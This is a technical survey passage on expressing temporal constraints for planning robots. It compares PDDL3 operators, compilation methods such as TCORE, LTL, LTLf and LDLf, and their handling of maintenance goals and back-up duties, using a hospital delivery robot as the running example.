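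The biggest omission is nesting. Users cannot put one operator inside another, except in the few combinations that have their own names. For example, `(sometime-after φ ψ)` is short for `(always (implies φ (sometime ψ)))`. There is no name for an `always` inside an `always`, which is needed to express "Once the fire alarm has sounded, stay out of the corridor for good."

Another missing operator is "until". With it, Gerevini and Long could require a truck that arrives at the depot to stay there until somebody has loaded it, or a rover with low energy to reach the recharging point within 10 time units and remain there until its battery is full. Similarly, a hospital robot that comes to the pharmacy for medicine must not leave without it. No `always` condition over the existing propositions can express this, because the state is the same whether a robot in the corridor with an empty gripper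 is on its way to the pharmacy or has left too early. A modeller therefore has to edit the domain again, adding a proposition `waiting` that becomes true when the robot arrives empty-handed and false when it picks up the medicine. The constraint `(always (implies (waiting) (robot_at pharmacy)))` then keeps the robot in place, and `(at end (not (waiting)))` ensures that it is no longer waiting when the plan ends.

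PDDL3 also lacks an operator for minimum durations. Gerevini and Long suggest adding one, `persist`, for a tourist who wants to spend at least two days in each city, or a taxi that must wait at the station for at least 10 time units. `hold-during` can't replace it because it needs clock times fixed in advance, whereas the tourist's two days start whenever the tourist arrives.

Gerevini and Long left out "next" for a different reason. Several things can happen in parallel in a PDDL plan, so the next state may result from something irrelevant. Suppose a rule requires the door to be open in the state after the robot knocks. If a cleaning machine moves elsewhere in the meantime, the next state is the one that results from that move. Plans also run in real time, where "next" has no fixed length. Gerevini and Long consider `always-within` more useful for judging plans because it sets a time limit.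 They concede that "next" has helped in writing rules that guide a planner's search, but that was not their purpose.

Even without nesting, these definitions are easy to get wrong. Gerevini and Long state that `(at-most-once φ)` is equivalent to `(always (implies φ (until φ (always (not φ)))))`. Their "until" requires its second condition to come true eventually, so the longer formula is false if φ stays true up to the last state. If a robot makes its only visit to ward A at the end of the plan, the plan satisfies their direct definition but not the longer formula. A weaker "until", which also allows φ to stay true to the end, makes the two equivalent.

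### Compiling the constraints away

*5th International Planning Competition* (Gerevini, 2006) reports that only 5 of the 12 competing planners handled any PDDL3 features. *Deterministic Planning in the Fifth International Planning Competition* (Gerevini and Saetti, 2009) still listed hard constraints among the issues that needed more research. Without built-in support, a compiler can translate the problem into one without constraints, as compilers do with other temporal formulas, so that any good classical planner can do the search. *LexiCon* relies on translation because in 2025 its developers found no planner that supported both constraints and conditional effects.

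The standard translator is TCORE, which Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, introduced. It handles the five operators that involve no numbers, apart from `at end`: `always`, `at-most-once`, `sometime-before`, `sometime` and `sometime-after`. Its main tool is *regression*, which computes what must be true before an action for a condition φ to be true after it. For an action a, the regression R(φ, a) replaces every proposition f in φ with

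Γ_f(a) ∨ (f ∧ ¬Γ_¬f(a)),

where Γ_f(a) is the condition under which a makes f true and Γ_¬f(a) is the condition under which a makes f false. In words, f will be true after the action if the action makes it true, or if it is true already and the action does not make it false.

TCORE first *grounds* the actions, writing out a separate copy of each one for every combination of objects. For instruction 2, it then regresses the forbidden condition `(robot_at iso)` through every copy. This gives the condition under which the action would break the rule, and TCORE adds the negation of that condition to the action's preconditions.

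| Driving action | The robot is in the isolation ward afterwards | New precondition |
|---|---|---|
| pharmacy to isolation ward | in every case | "false", so the robot can never take this action |
| ward A to isolation ward | in every case | "false" |
| pharmacy to corridor | only if it was there before | none needed |
| isolation ward to ward A | in no case | none needed |

The translation closes the two entrances to the isolation ward. It needs no memory proposition, because no plan can break the rule. If the goal uses `has_entered_iso` instead, a planner can add a move into the ward and keep searching from there, although every plan that starts this way is invalid.

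An order constraint requires memory. For "ward B before ward A", TCORE adds a proposition `seen_B`, which works like the earlier `visited_B`, and makes it a precondition of every action that takes the robot to ward A. For `at-most-once`, a similar proposition records whether φ has been true, and TCORE blocks any action that would make φ true again after it has become false. As with `always`, no later action can repair a violation of these constraints, so the planner can discard a partial plan as soon as it would break one.

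TCORE handles `sometime` and `sometime-after` differently, because an unfinished plan can still satisfy them later. For "after ward A, go to the charger", it adds a proposition `hold` that is true at the start unless the robot begins in ward A. Driving to ward A makes `hold` false, driving to the charger makes it true, and the goal requires it to be true at the end. Before translating the problem, TCORE checks whether the initial state already violates an `always` or `sometime-before` constraint. If it does, TCORE reports that the problem has no solution. Otherwise, the translated problem has a solution exactly when the original has one.

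To test TCORE, Bonassi and colleagues built 416 problems from five domains of the 2006 competition. They took plans that satisfied many of the competition's preferences and made the satisfied preferences hard constraints, so every problem was solvable. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, TCORE combined with a classical planner solved 311. The best competing translator, which accepts a much larger part of temporal logic and builds automata from the formulas, solved 235. The best planner with built-in support for the constraints solved 228, and SGPlan, which had won first prize for non-optimal planning in 2006, solved 50. In *Planning with PDDL3 Qualitative Constraints for Cost-Optimal Solutions Through Compilation*, Bonassi, Scala and Gerevini later required the shortest plan for each of the same problems. TCORE solved 277, while the automata-based translator solved 83 with the planner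 that suited it best. TCORE also produces much smaller translations. In a production-scheduling domain, they had about 3,900 effects on average, compared with about 450,000 for the automata-based translator.

TCORE's weak point is grounding, the step that writes out each action for specific objects. In a domain where trucks buy goods at markets, it solved only 22 of 98 problems and often failed before grounding finished, while the automata-based translator solved 58. A hospital with 200 rooms could need up to 39,800 copies of the driving action, one for each ordered pair of rooms.

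Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, avoid this by translating the general action without filling in its parameters. Their LiftedTCORE translator regresses `(robot_at iso)` through `drive`, which gives "`?to` is the isolation ward, or the robot is in the isolation ward and `?from` is somewhere else". The second case cannot occur, so the new precondition amounts to "`?to` is not the isolation ward", and this one line covers all 200 rooms. Their other translator, LCC, doesn't use regression. It adds the rule "the robot is not in the isolation ward" to the preconditions of every action, so the robot can still drive in but cannot do anything afterwards. Since a plan might end right after the robot drives in, LCC also adds a last action that checks the final state.

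On 280 problems based on the latest planning competition, LCC solved 246, TCORE 245 and LiftedTCORE 238. An earlier translator for general temporal logic that also avoids grounding solved 158, but it could not process two of the seven domains. On the 200 problems it could process, LCC and TCORE each solved 173. The new methods do not solve noticeably more problems than TCORE, but their translated problems are much smaller, with 7 or 8 actions each compared with an average of about 21,000 for TCORE. Mantenoglou and colleagues expect the smaller size to matter more as planners that work without grounding improve. TCORE still outperformed LCC and LiftedTCORE on problems with hundreds of constraints.

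None of these translators handles deadlines. Marzal and colleagues show how TempLM, a planner built for problems with deadlines, could represent all ten operators by tracking the earliest and latest time at which each necessary fact can become true. In their example, a truck must deliver a crate to a distributor, and TempLM calculates that the crate cannot arrive before time 22. Under `within 20`, it immediately detects that the problem has no solution. Under `within 25`, only one of the two routes is fast enough, and TempLM calculates that the truck must reach the stop on that route by time 13. Under `within 40`, both routes remain possible.

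## Linear temporal logic on finite and infinite traces

PDDL3 has no "until", does not allow nested operators, and describes only plans that end. Linear temporal logic has none of these restrictions. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed it for programs such as operating systems, which are supposed to answer requests indefinitely. Such a program has no final output to check, so its specification has to describe what it does while it runs. A robot that serves two wards around the clock is the same kind of system, and Pnueli mentions programs that drive robots as a possible application.

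Pnueli's version had only G and F. X and U came later, as Vardi (2025) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*. *On the temporal analysis of fairness* (Gabbay, Pnueli and colleagues, 1980) found that some requirements about responding to requests needed U.

### Syntax and semantics

The simplest formulas are single propositions. From formulas φ and ψ one can build ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, Xφ and φ U ψ. A trace has positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a formula can be true at some positions and false at others:

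- A proposition p is true at position i if p belongs to the set of propositions at i.
- ¬φ is true at i if φ is false there, and φ ∧ ψ is true at i if both parts are.
- Xφ is true at i if φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at i if ψ is true at some position j ≥ i and φ is true at every position from i to j − 1.

The other operators are abbreviations. Fφ stands for "true U φ", and Gφ stands for ¬F¬φ. A weaker until, φ W ψ, stands for (φ U ψ) ∨ Gφ, so it is also true if φ holds forever, even if ψ never does. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. The present counts as part of the future, so F `med_A` is true if the medicine is already in ward A.

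### Evaluating a nested formula

"Whenever the robot docks, it stays docked until charged" needs one new proposition, `charged`, which means that the battery is full. The formula is

G(`at_charger` → (`at_charger` U `charged`)).

*From Church and Prior to PSL* (Vardi, 2008) gives a formula of the same shape for a request that must stay in place until the system grants it.

Suppose the robot docks three times, leaves too early the second time, and finally drives to ward B and stays there forever. The formula is easiest to evaluate backwards, using two facts. φ U ψ is true now exactly when either ψ is true now, or φ is true now and φ U ψ is true at the next position. Gφ is true now exactly when φ is true now and Gφ is true at the next position.

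| Position | Robot | `at_charger` U `charged` | `at_charger` → (`at_charger` U `charged`) | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | in ward A | false | true | false |
| 1 | on the charger | true | true | false |
| 2 | on the charger, battery full | true | true | false |
| 3 | in the corridor | false | true | false |
| 4 | on the charger | false | false | false |
| 5 | in the corridor | false | true | true |
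| 6 | on the charger | true | true | true |
| 7 | on the charger, battery full | true | true | true |
| 8 onwards | in ward B | false | true | true |

The U formula is false at position 4 because the robot leaves before the battery is full. Since the robot is on the charger at that position, the implication is false too. G requires the implication to hold at every position from 0 on, so the whole formula is false at position 0 and the trace violates the instruction. From position 5 on, the robot follows the instruction, and the whole formula is true there.

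The closest PDDL3 constraint, `(sometime-after (robot_at charger) (charged))`, accepts this trace, because the full battery at position 7 also counts for the interrupted visit.

### What nesting makes possible

PDDL3 cannot express the instruction "Once the fire alarm has sounded, stay out of the corridor for good", but LTL can, as G(`alarm` → G ¬`at_corridor`).

"Recharge after each visit to ward A" was another failure, because a single recharge could serve several visits. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014), in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, list a standard pattern from business process modelling that prevents this, G(a → X(¬a U b)). It requires a b after every a, with no other a in between. The pattern suits events that take one step. A robot that spends two steps in ward A would violate it during its first visit, so for visits of any length the formula needs another U:

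G(`at_A` → (`at_A` U (¬`at_A` U `at_charger`))).

In words, whenever the robot is in ward A, it stays there until some moment, and from that moment it stays out of ward A until it is on the charger.

LTL can also express what PDDL3 can, as long as time is counted in steps. For example, "within 3 steps" is φ ∨ Xφ ∨ XXφ ∨ XXXφ. LTL has no clock, so it can't express a deadline in minutes. De Giacomo and colleagues give a formula for each of the ten PDDL3 operators, but their version of `at-most-once`, G(φ → (φ W ¬φ)), is true of every trace, because whenever φ is true, it stays true either forever or until it becomes false. The correct formula is G(φ → (φ W G¬φ)), which is Gerevini and Long's formula with weak until (W) in place of until.

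### Safety and liveness

Only some instructions can fail at an identifiable moment. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes this distinction. It treats a *property* as the set of acceptable infinite traces.

A *safety* property is one where every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a trace that satisfies it. A *liveness* property is one where every finite beginning can be continued into a trace that satisfies it.

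| Intention | Formula | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter the isolation ward | G ¬`at_iso` | safety | one state in the ward is a permanent violation |
| Deliver the medicine within 2 steps | `med_A` ∨ X `med_A` ∨ XX `med_A` | safety | a failure is final after 2 steps |
| Deliver the medicine eventually | F `med_A` | liveness | delivery can always come later |
| Keep coming back to both wards | GF `at_A` ∧ GF `at_B` | liveness | endless patrols can follow any beginning |
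| Stay docked until charged | G(`at_charger` → (`at_charger` U `charged`)) | neither | leaving early is a visible violation, but waiting forever at a dead socket is not |

A nurse who reads the robot's log can find the step at which it broke a safety rule. But the nurse can't tell from any finite log that the robot has broken the liveness property "keep coming back to both wards", because the robot may still return later. Staff who want to detect violations therefore need to set a deadline for each return, which turns the liveness property into a safety property.

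These definitions cover every sequence of states, including those that are impossible in the building. If the only door to ward A jams permanently, the robot can no longer deliver the medicine, but F `med_A` is still a liveness property.

The docking rule is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. The first, G(`at_charger` → (`at_charger` W `charged`)), forbids leaving early. The second, G(`at_charger` → F `charged`), rules out waiting forever. Alpern and Schneider use topology to prove that every property P splits in this way. The safety property S contains every trace whose finite beginnings all have a continuation in P. It is a safety property because a trace outside S has a beginning with no continuation in P, so every other trace with that beginning is also outside S. The liveness property L contains all traces in P and all traces outside S. The traces in both S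 and L are therefore exactly those in P.

L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If the beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

The theorem is less informative than it may sound, because Alpern and Schneider also prove that, if there are at least two possible states, every property is the conjunction of two liveness properties. The particular safety part S is useful in practice because it covers every violation a monitor could catch. *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic* (Sistla, 1994) gives a way to recognise some safety formulas by their form. A formula expresses a safety property if it uses no temporal operators except W and X and has "not" only directly in front of propositions.

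### The same formulas on finite traces

Most jobs end, so their traces are finite. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) studies LTLf, which keeps the syntax of LTL but evaluates formulas on positions 0 to n. The position j in the definition of U can be at most n, and Xφ is false at position n because there is no next position.

LTLf therefore has two "next" operators. At the last position of a finite trace, Xφ and X¬φ are both false, whereas at each position of an infinite trace exactly one of them is true. The *weak next*, ¬X¬φ, requires φ only if there is another step. Suppose the robot must disinfect itself in the step after it leaves the isolation ward, and the run stops just as it leaves. The robot has broken the rule if the rule uses X, but not if it uses weak next. LTLf can also mark the end of the trace with the formula `Last`,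 short for ¬X true.

A bigger change concerns long-run intentions. On infinite traces, GF p means that p is true again and again, and FG p means that p eventually becomes true and stays true. If the robot alternates between the two wards forever, GF `at_A` is true and FG `at_A` is false. On a finite trace, both formulas say only that p is true in the last state:

- Suppose GF p is true. Then from every position there is a position at or after it where p is true. From position n, the only candidate is n itself, so p is true at n. Conversely, if p is true at n, then n serves as the later position for every starting point.
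- Suppose FG p is true. Then p is true at every position from some i to n, which includes n. Conversely, if p is true at n, choosing i = n makes FG p true.

"Keep coming back to the charger" and "finally settle on the charger" therefore both mean "end on the charger". Instruction 4 is again impossible, because the robot cannot end in both wards. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that nesting G and F directly is pointless in LTLf. Nesting them is still useful with a condition in between, as in G(`at_A` → F `at_charger`), which means "after every visit to ward A, go to the charger at some point".

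### When a formula can safely move

Many people learn temporal formulas from work on infinite traces and then use them for plans, which are finite. De Giacomo and colleagues show that this is often harmless and give a test for when it is. Their test extends a finite trace with infinitely many steps in which a marker `end` is true and all other propositions are false. A formula is *insensitive to infiniteness* if it has the same truth value on every finite trace and its extension.

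Standard LTL software can run the test by checking whether the original formula and a version that explicitly ignores everything after `end` agree on every extended trace. Of 18 standard patterns for business processes, 17 passed. The exception was meant to require that task b never comes directly after task a. On finite traces, its formula also prohibits task a from being last, a restriction that appears in none of the informal descriptions.

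Another way of extending a finite trace is to repeat its last state forever, which Bauer and Haslum described as the usual convention in planning. Every formula without X then keeps its truth value, because nothing changes after the last state. De Giacomo and colleagues consider repetition suitable when propositions describe states, as they do for the hospital robot, and their own method more natural when propositions stand for actions. The choice affects which formulas can move:

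| Formula | Same value if only `end` is true afterwards? | Same value if the last state repeats? |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬`at_iso` | yes | yes |
| G(`at_charger` → (`at_charger` U `charged`)) | yes | yes |
| G `cold` | no, because `cold` becomes false | yes |
| GF `at_A` | no, because the visits stop | yes |
| G(`at_charger` → X `at_charger`) | yes | no, if the run ends on the charger |

A formula can keep its truth value but lose the intention it was written to express. For example, GF `at_A` passes in the right-hand column only because it means "end in ward A" on both kinds of trace.

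Moving an automaton from infinite to finite traces carries a similar risk. An automaton for infinite traces accepts if it visits certain memory states infinitely often. Several papers, including Gerevini and Saetti's article on the 2006 planning competition, proposed reusing it for finite traces by accepting whenever the run ends in one of those states. De Giacomo and colleagues refute this with a formula requiring that a occurs, that every a is followed by a later b and every b by a later a, and that a and b never occur together. Only infinite traces can satisfy this formula, so a correct automaton for finite traces must reject every trace, but the reused one accepts some.

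### Every second day

A patient in ward B needs a tablet every second day, starting today. The patient may also have one on request on the days in between. Let each step of the trace be one day, and let `dose` be true on days when the robot brings a tablet. The instruction requires `dose` to be true at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, and allows it to be true or false at the others.

One attempt is `dose` ∧ G(`dose` → XX `dose`). But if the patient asks for a tablet on day 1, this formula also requires one on every later odd day. Another attempt is `dose` ∧ G(`dose` → X ¬`dose`) ∧ G(¬`dose` → X `dose`), which requires strict alternation and so prohibits tablets on request.

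Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that no LTL formula works. Let Tᵢ be the trace in which the robot brings a tablet every day except day i. Wolper shows that a formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value on all traces Tᵢ with i > n. The proof builds up the formula piece by piece:

- The proposition `dose` is true at position 0 of all these traces, because the missed day comes later.
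- If φ and ψ each have the same value on all these traces, so do ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ.
- Xφ is true on Tᵢ exactly when φ is true on Tᵢ₋₁, because moving one step ahead brings the missed day one step closer. φ has one X fewer, so the claim already covers it.
- For φ U ψ, the claim already covers φ and ψ. If ψ is true on these traces, φ U ψ is true on all of them. If both are false, φ U ψ is false on all of them. If only φ is true, φ U ψ has the same value on Tᵢ as on Tᵢ₋₁, and repeating this step shows that all the values equal the one on Tₙ₊₁.

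The traces Tₙ₊₁ and Tₙ₊₂ differ in whether the missed day is even or odd, so one satisfies the instruction and the other violates it. But the formula has the same truth value on both. The same argument works for every third day, every seventh day and so on.

An automaton needs only two memory states, "due" and "free". It starts in "due", where it rejects the trace if `dose` is false and otherwise moves to "free". From "free" it moves back to "due" whatever happens.

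On finite traces, LTLf can express exactly the *star-free* languages, which are the sets of traces built from conditions on single states by union, concatenation (one part after another) and complement (everything else). Regular expressions also have the star, which repeats a pattern any number of times. The pattern "tablet day, free day, tablet day, free day" needs the star, but some other uses of it are avoidable. For example, "`cold` repeated to the end" is the complement of "anything, then a state that is not `cold`, then anything".

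*On the Expressive Power of Temporal Logic* (Cohen, Perrin and Pin, 1993) describes an algorithm that decides whether temporal logic can express a given regular language. Roughly, it checks for counting, which means an input that, when repeated, keeps cycling the language's smallest automaton through two or more states. In the tablet example, a daily tablet switches the automaton back and forth between "due" and "free".

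### Which instructions need a count

Ordinary alternate-day dosing does not need one if tablets on the other days are forbidden. The trace then shows what is due, because the robot only has to do the opposite of what it did yesterday. The problem arises when the required event may also happen at other times, so that yesterday's tablet may have been either the scheduled one or an extra. Other examples are:

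- changing an air filter every seventh day, with extra changes whenever it looks dirty
- inspecting every tenth delivery, with spot checks on others
- making sure that a lamp is off at the end of the shift, when the trace records only presses of a switch that turns it on and off.

To work around this limit for a 30-day prescription, a modeller can list all 15 compulsory days with nested X's. If the state includes a calendar, a proposition `tablet_day` can mark those days, and the instruction becomes G(`tablet_day` → `dose`). The modeller can also add a bit that flips every day. The same kind of memory in classical PDDL lets even a final-state goal express instructions that LTLf cannot express without extra propositions.

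Wolper considers a logical version of the same trick, in which the formula is true if *there is some* hidden proposition q that alternates strictly from the start, and `dose` is true whenever q is. This solves the problem, but allowing hidden propositions in general makes it far harder to check whether a formula can be satisfied. No fixed-height tower of exponentials in the formula's length bounds the time required.

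### Linear dynamic logic

De Giacomo and Vardi solve the problem at much lower cost with *linear dynamic logic* on finite traces, LDLf. It puts regular expressions inside the temporal operators. The expression ρ describes a stretch of the trace, starting now:

- ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch matching ρ ends at a position where φ is true.
- [ρ]φ means that every stretch matching ρ ends at a position where φ is true.

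In ρ, a condition on a state uses up one step, a semicolon means "followed by", a plus sign means "or", and a star means "repeated zero or more times". The tablet instruction becomes

[(true; true)*] `dose`.

The expression "true; true" matches any two steps. Repeating it matches any even number of steps, including zero, so `dose` must be true at exactly the positions where it is due.

A real robot takes many steps a day. Suppose that `morning` is true in one step each day, and that this is when scheduled tablets are due. The instruction is then

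[(¬`morning`\*; `morning`; ¬`morning`\*; `morning`)\*; ¬`morning`\*] (`morning` → `dose`).

The expression in square brackets matches any stretch of the trace that contains an even number of mornings. If a morning comes right after such a stretch, a tablet is due.

The familiar temporal operators are special cases in LDLf, where F p is ⟨true\*⟩p, G p is [true\*]p and X p is ⟨true⟩p. The docking rule becomes [true\*](`at_charger` → ⟨`at_charger`\*⟩`charged`). LDLf expresses exactly the regular languages, so it still cannot require equal numbers of visits to both wards. Checking whether a formula can be satisfied is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL and LTLf.

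Plain regular expressions are as expressive as LDLf, but they have no operators for "and" or "not". Combining the tablet schedule with "never enter the isolation ward" would mean merging the two patterns by hand, whereas in LDLf it takes one ∧. Adding these operators to regular expressions would again make reasoning require an extreme amount of computation.

The main evidence that the limit matters in practice comes from chip design. Vardi, who helped develop a specification language for Intel from 1997, reports that the team rejected LTL because it could not express many properties that Intel's existing language could. The team also rejected automata-based extensions, expecting engineers to find them too difficult. It chose LTL with regular expressions, which later became part of an industry standard and very popular with engineers. In a 2025 lecture, Vardi declares LTL dead and recommends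 linear dynamic logic instead.

Reinforcement learning researchers have not followed this advice. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) report in *Do It for HER* that most work that specifies rewards in logic still uses LTLf. They criticise LTLf because its propositions can only be true or false, not because it cannot count. Someone therefore has to write separate code to decide when a robot's coordinates count as "at the shelf" or a parcel as "light enough". Their alternative allows arithmetic conditions inside the formula, such as a distance being below a threshold.

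## Maintenance: keeping a condition true and restoring it

Instruction 3, "keep the vaccine fridge cold", is ambiguous even though it concerns a single proposition, `cold`. A fridge warms up when a nurse holds the door open or the power fails, and the instruction does not specify how much warmth the staff will tolerate. At least four formulas are plausible translations, and they accept different traces.

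### Four readings of "keep it cold"

A *warm spell* is an unbroken stretch of states in which `cold` is false.

| Reading | LTL | PDDL3 |
|---|---|---|
| The fridge is never warm | G `cold` | `(always (cold))` |
| It is cold from some point on | FG `cold` | `(at end (cold))` |
| Every warm spell ends | G(¬`cold` → F `cold`) | `(sometime-after (not (cold)) (cold))` |
| Every warm spell ends within 2 steps | G(¬`cold` → (X `cold` ∨ XX `cold`)) | `(always-within 2 (not (cold)) (cold))` |

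The formula for "every warm spell ends" is equivalent to GF `cold`. On finite traces, GF `cold` and FG `cold` both mean "cold in the last state", so PDDL3 can distinguish only three of the four readings. On infinite traces, all four differ:

| Trace | Never warm | Cold from some point on | Every spell ends | Within 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm for 1 step, then cold forever | no | yes | yes | yes |
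| Warm for 5 steps, then cold forever | no | yes | yes | no |
| Alternately cold and warm forever | no | no | yes | yes |
| Warm spells of 1, 2, 3, … steps, with one cold step after each | no | no | yes | no |

For any two readings, at least one of these traces satisfies one and violates the other. "Never warm" is the strictest reading and "every spell ends" is the loosest. The last trace satisfies the loosest reading even though its warm spells grow without limit and would ruin any vaccine. Staff probably want the last reading, with the number of steps set by how long the vaccine survives warmth. Even that reading does not limit the total warm time, since a fridge that alternates between cold and warm satisfies it while being warm half the time.

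### How maintenance differs from avoidance

G `cold` has the same logical form as G ¬`at_iso`, the formula for never being in the isolation ward. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) develops planning techniques for conditions that must be false throughout a plan, and "the fridge is warm" could be one such condition. The two formulas differ in what usually causes a violation. The robot normally enters the isolation ward through its own actions, so it can avoid the ward by staying on its charger, but staying there may not keep the fridge cold, because the fridge warms up as a result of what other people do.

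Classical planning cannot represent this difference, because nothing changes in its models unless the robot acts. If the fridge starts cold and none of the robot's actions can warm it, every plan satisfies `(always (cold))`, including the empty one.

In *Maintainability*, Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000) add *exogenous* actions, which the agent does not control. They consider "always" too strong for maintenance when such actions can occur. They also reject *stability*, which requires the system to reach a good state in finitely many steps and keep returning to good states whatever the exogenous actions are. A robot cannot guarantee this for the fridge if a nurse keeps reopening the door.

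Their weaker notion allows for interference. A condition is *k-maintainable* if the agent has a policy that makes it true within k steps from any state the system can reach, provided nobody interferes during those steps. If somebody interferes, the k steps start again from the new state. One of their examples is a self-repairing database. When a user deletes the record of a department's manager, a rule automatically deletes the department and the records of its other employees, which makes the data consistent again. A constant stream of deletions could keep the database inconsistent forever, so real systems block new updates until the repair is finished.

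The number k also determines how much disturbance the system can cope with. If the robot needs at most 3 steps of 2 minutes each to get the fridge cold again, it can always finish as long as disturbances are at least 6 minutes apart.

LTL can express this kind of maintenance if a proposition `disturbed` is true whenever somebody other than the robot acted in the latest step. For k = 2, the formula is

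G((¬`cold` ∧ X ¬`disturbed` ∧ XX ¬`disturbed`) → (X `cold` ∨ XX `cold`)).

If a nurse opens the door every second step and the fridge never gets cold, this formula is true, whereas all four earlier readings are false. Only a warm spell that the robot had time to end makes the formula false.

### Acting before or after the fridge warms up

Researchers who design software agents distinguish two ways of pursuing a maintenance goal. A *reactive* agent restores the condition after it becomes false, while a *proactive* agent acts when it predicts that the condition will become false. A reactive robot can satisfy "every warm spell ends" but not G `cold`, because the fridge has already been warm by the time the robot acts.

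*Satisfying Maintenance Goals* (Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2008) argues that an agent must look ahead to avoid violating a maintenance goal through its own actions. Suppose the fridge door is ajar, the fridge will be warm in 4 steps, and delivering the medicine takes 6. A robot that looks ahead closes the door before it sets off. If closing the door would make the delivery late, every way of delivering on time violates the maintenance goal. For such cases, the paper discusses revising the other goal, which here could mean accepting a later delivery.

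Any policy that keeps the fridge cold satisfies G `cold`, so the goal formula leaves the method open. But a formula can be stricter than the intention behind it. *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (2021) criticises earlier work for treating a commitment to maintain p as a commitment to "always p". That treatment excludes cases where p lapses and somebody restores it, as when a gardener lets a lawn grow a little and then mows it.

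### After the last action

Like final-state goals, PDDL3 constraints do not guarantee anything about what happens after the plan ends. If the door is ajar and the fridge will be warm in 4 steps, a robot with 3 actions left can finish its plan and satisfy `(always (cold))` without closing the door.

One fix is to require whatever keeps the fridge cold, as in the goal `(and (cold) (door_closed) (plugged_in))`. This protects the vaccine until somebody opens the door again.

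A more thorough fix is to replace the plan with a policy, which has no last action, and to evaluate the formula on infinite traces. The policies of Nakamura and colleagues work this way. The modeller then has to describe what other people might do, and the stricter readings may become impossible to guarantee. For example, no policy can ensure G `cold` if a power cut can warm the fridge faster than the robot can react.

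### After the first breach

If the fridge becomes warm at step 5, G `cold` is false whatever happens next, so a robot that then closes the door and one that never does both get the value 0. The two-step reading has the same problem after the third warm step in a row. FG `cold` and GF `cold` avoid this problem because they are liveness properties, but they tolerate any delay. Turning `(always (cold))` into a PDDL3 preference does not help either, because Gerevini and Long do not distinguish degrees of violation, and one warm state incurs the same penalty as a hundred.

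Adding a recovery clause to the strict rule G `cold` gives G `cold` ∧ G(¬`cold` → F `cold`), which is equivalent to G `cold` because the strict rule already implies the recovery clause. A recovery clause makes a difference only if it replaces the strict rule or is written as a separate formula.

Logicians know this problem from *contrary-to-duty obligations*, which apply when someone violates another obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it is not full, ought to make sure an order is placed next. For the fridge, the back-up duty could be to move the vaccines to a spare fridge.

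Such duties caused problems for formal logic long before anyone applied it to robots. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) presents the classic example, from 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbour. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells the neighbour he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell the neighbour he is coming. He does not go. In standard deontic logic, the usual logic of "ought", the first two sentences imply that he ought to tell the neighbour, and the last two imply that he ought not to. These conclusions contradict each other in that logic, although the four sentences are consistent in ordinary language.

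Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL may be unsuitable for norms for a related reason. People can violate a norm without making the system of norms inconsistent, and the law may accept a violation if they compensate for it. If G `cold` represents the duty, a violation would be the contradiction G `cold` ∧ ¬`cold`, so a rule such as "if this duty is violated, move the vaccines" would never apply.

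Governatori also tries an LTL formalisation with a special operator for compensation and tests it on a fictional privacy act:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the illegal collection.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. About a dozen legal professionals agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal, but the formulas classify the company as compliant. They represent "permitted to collect" as F "collects", meaning that the company eventually collects, so the illegal collection itself satisfies the formula for permission.

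Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in this translation of "permitted" and not in LTL. They write three formulas that divide all possible runs into fully compliant, weakly compliant and violating ones, and the company's run is correctly classified as violating. With a proposition `moved` for "the vaccines are in the spare fridge", the same approach gives:

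- fully compliant: G `cold`
- weakly compliant: F ¬`cold` ∧ G(¬`cold` → F `moved`)
- violating: F(¬`cold` ∧ G ¬`moved`)

This answers the claim that LTL cannot separate the acceptable runs from the others. Governatori had conceded that the paradox affects only one formalisation. The remaining objection is that people have to work out which runs are legal before they can write the formulas. That takes a minute for the fridge but would be a serious burden for a statute full of exceptions. The three formulas also need a ranking from outside LTL, because each is only true or false. If the staff set a deadline for moving the vaccines, a robot that misses it again has no guidance unless there is a further duty for that case.

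A back-up duty also depends on detecting the violation correctly. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a 3 × 3 grid. The arm had to keep the cube out of the centre cell and, if the cube was there anyway, push it to the nearest legal cell. In one experiment, a rule change during the run left the cube in the centre illegally in 152 of 400 runs, and the arm had moved it out by the next time step in 114 of them. In the main experiment, the back-up duty applied 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre, because the arm had misjudged the cube's position from camera images. A hospital robot with a faulty thermometer could similarly move vaccines out of a fridge that was cold enough.

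### Counting the warm steps

If an agent receives the same penalty for any failure to comply, it has no incentive to perform the back-up duty once it has violated the main one. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) therefore suggests grading penalties by how much of the set of norms the agent violates. For the fridge, the simplest version is a fixed penalty for every warm step, which gives the agent a reason to end each warm spell early.

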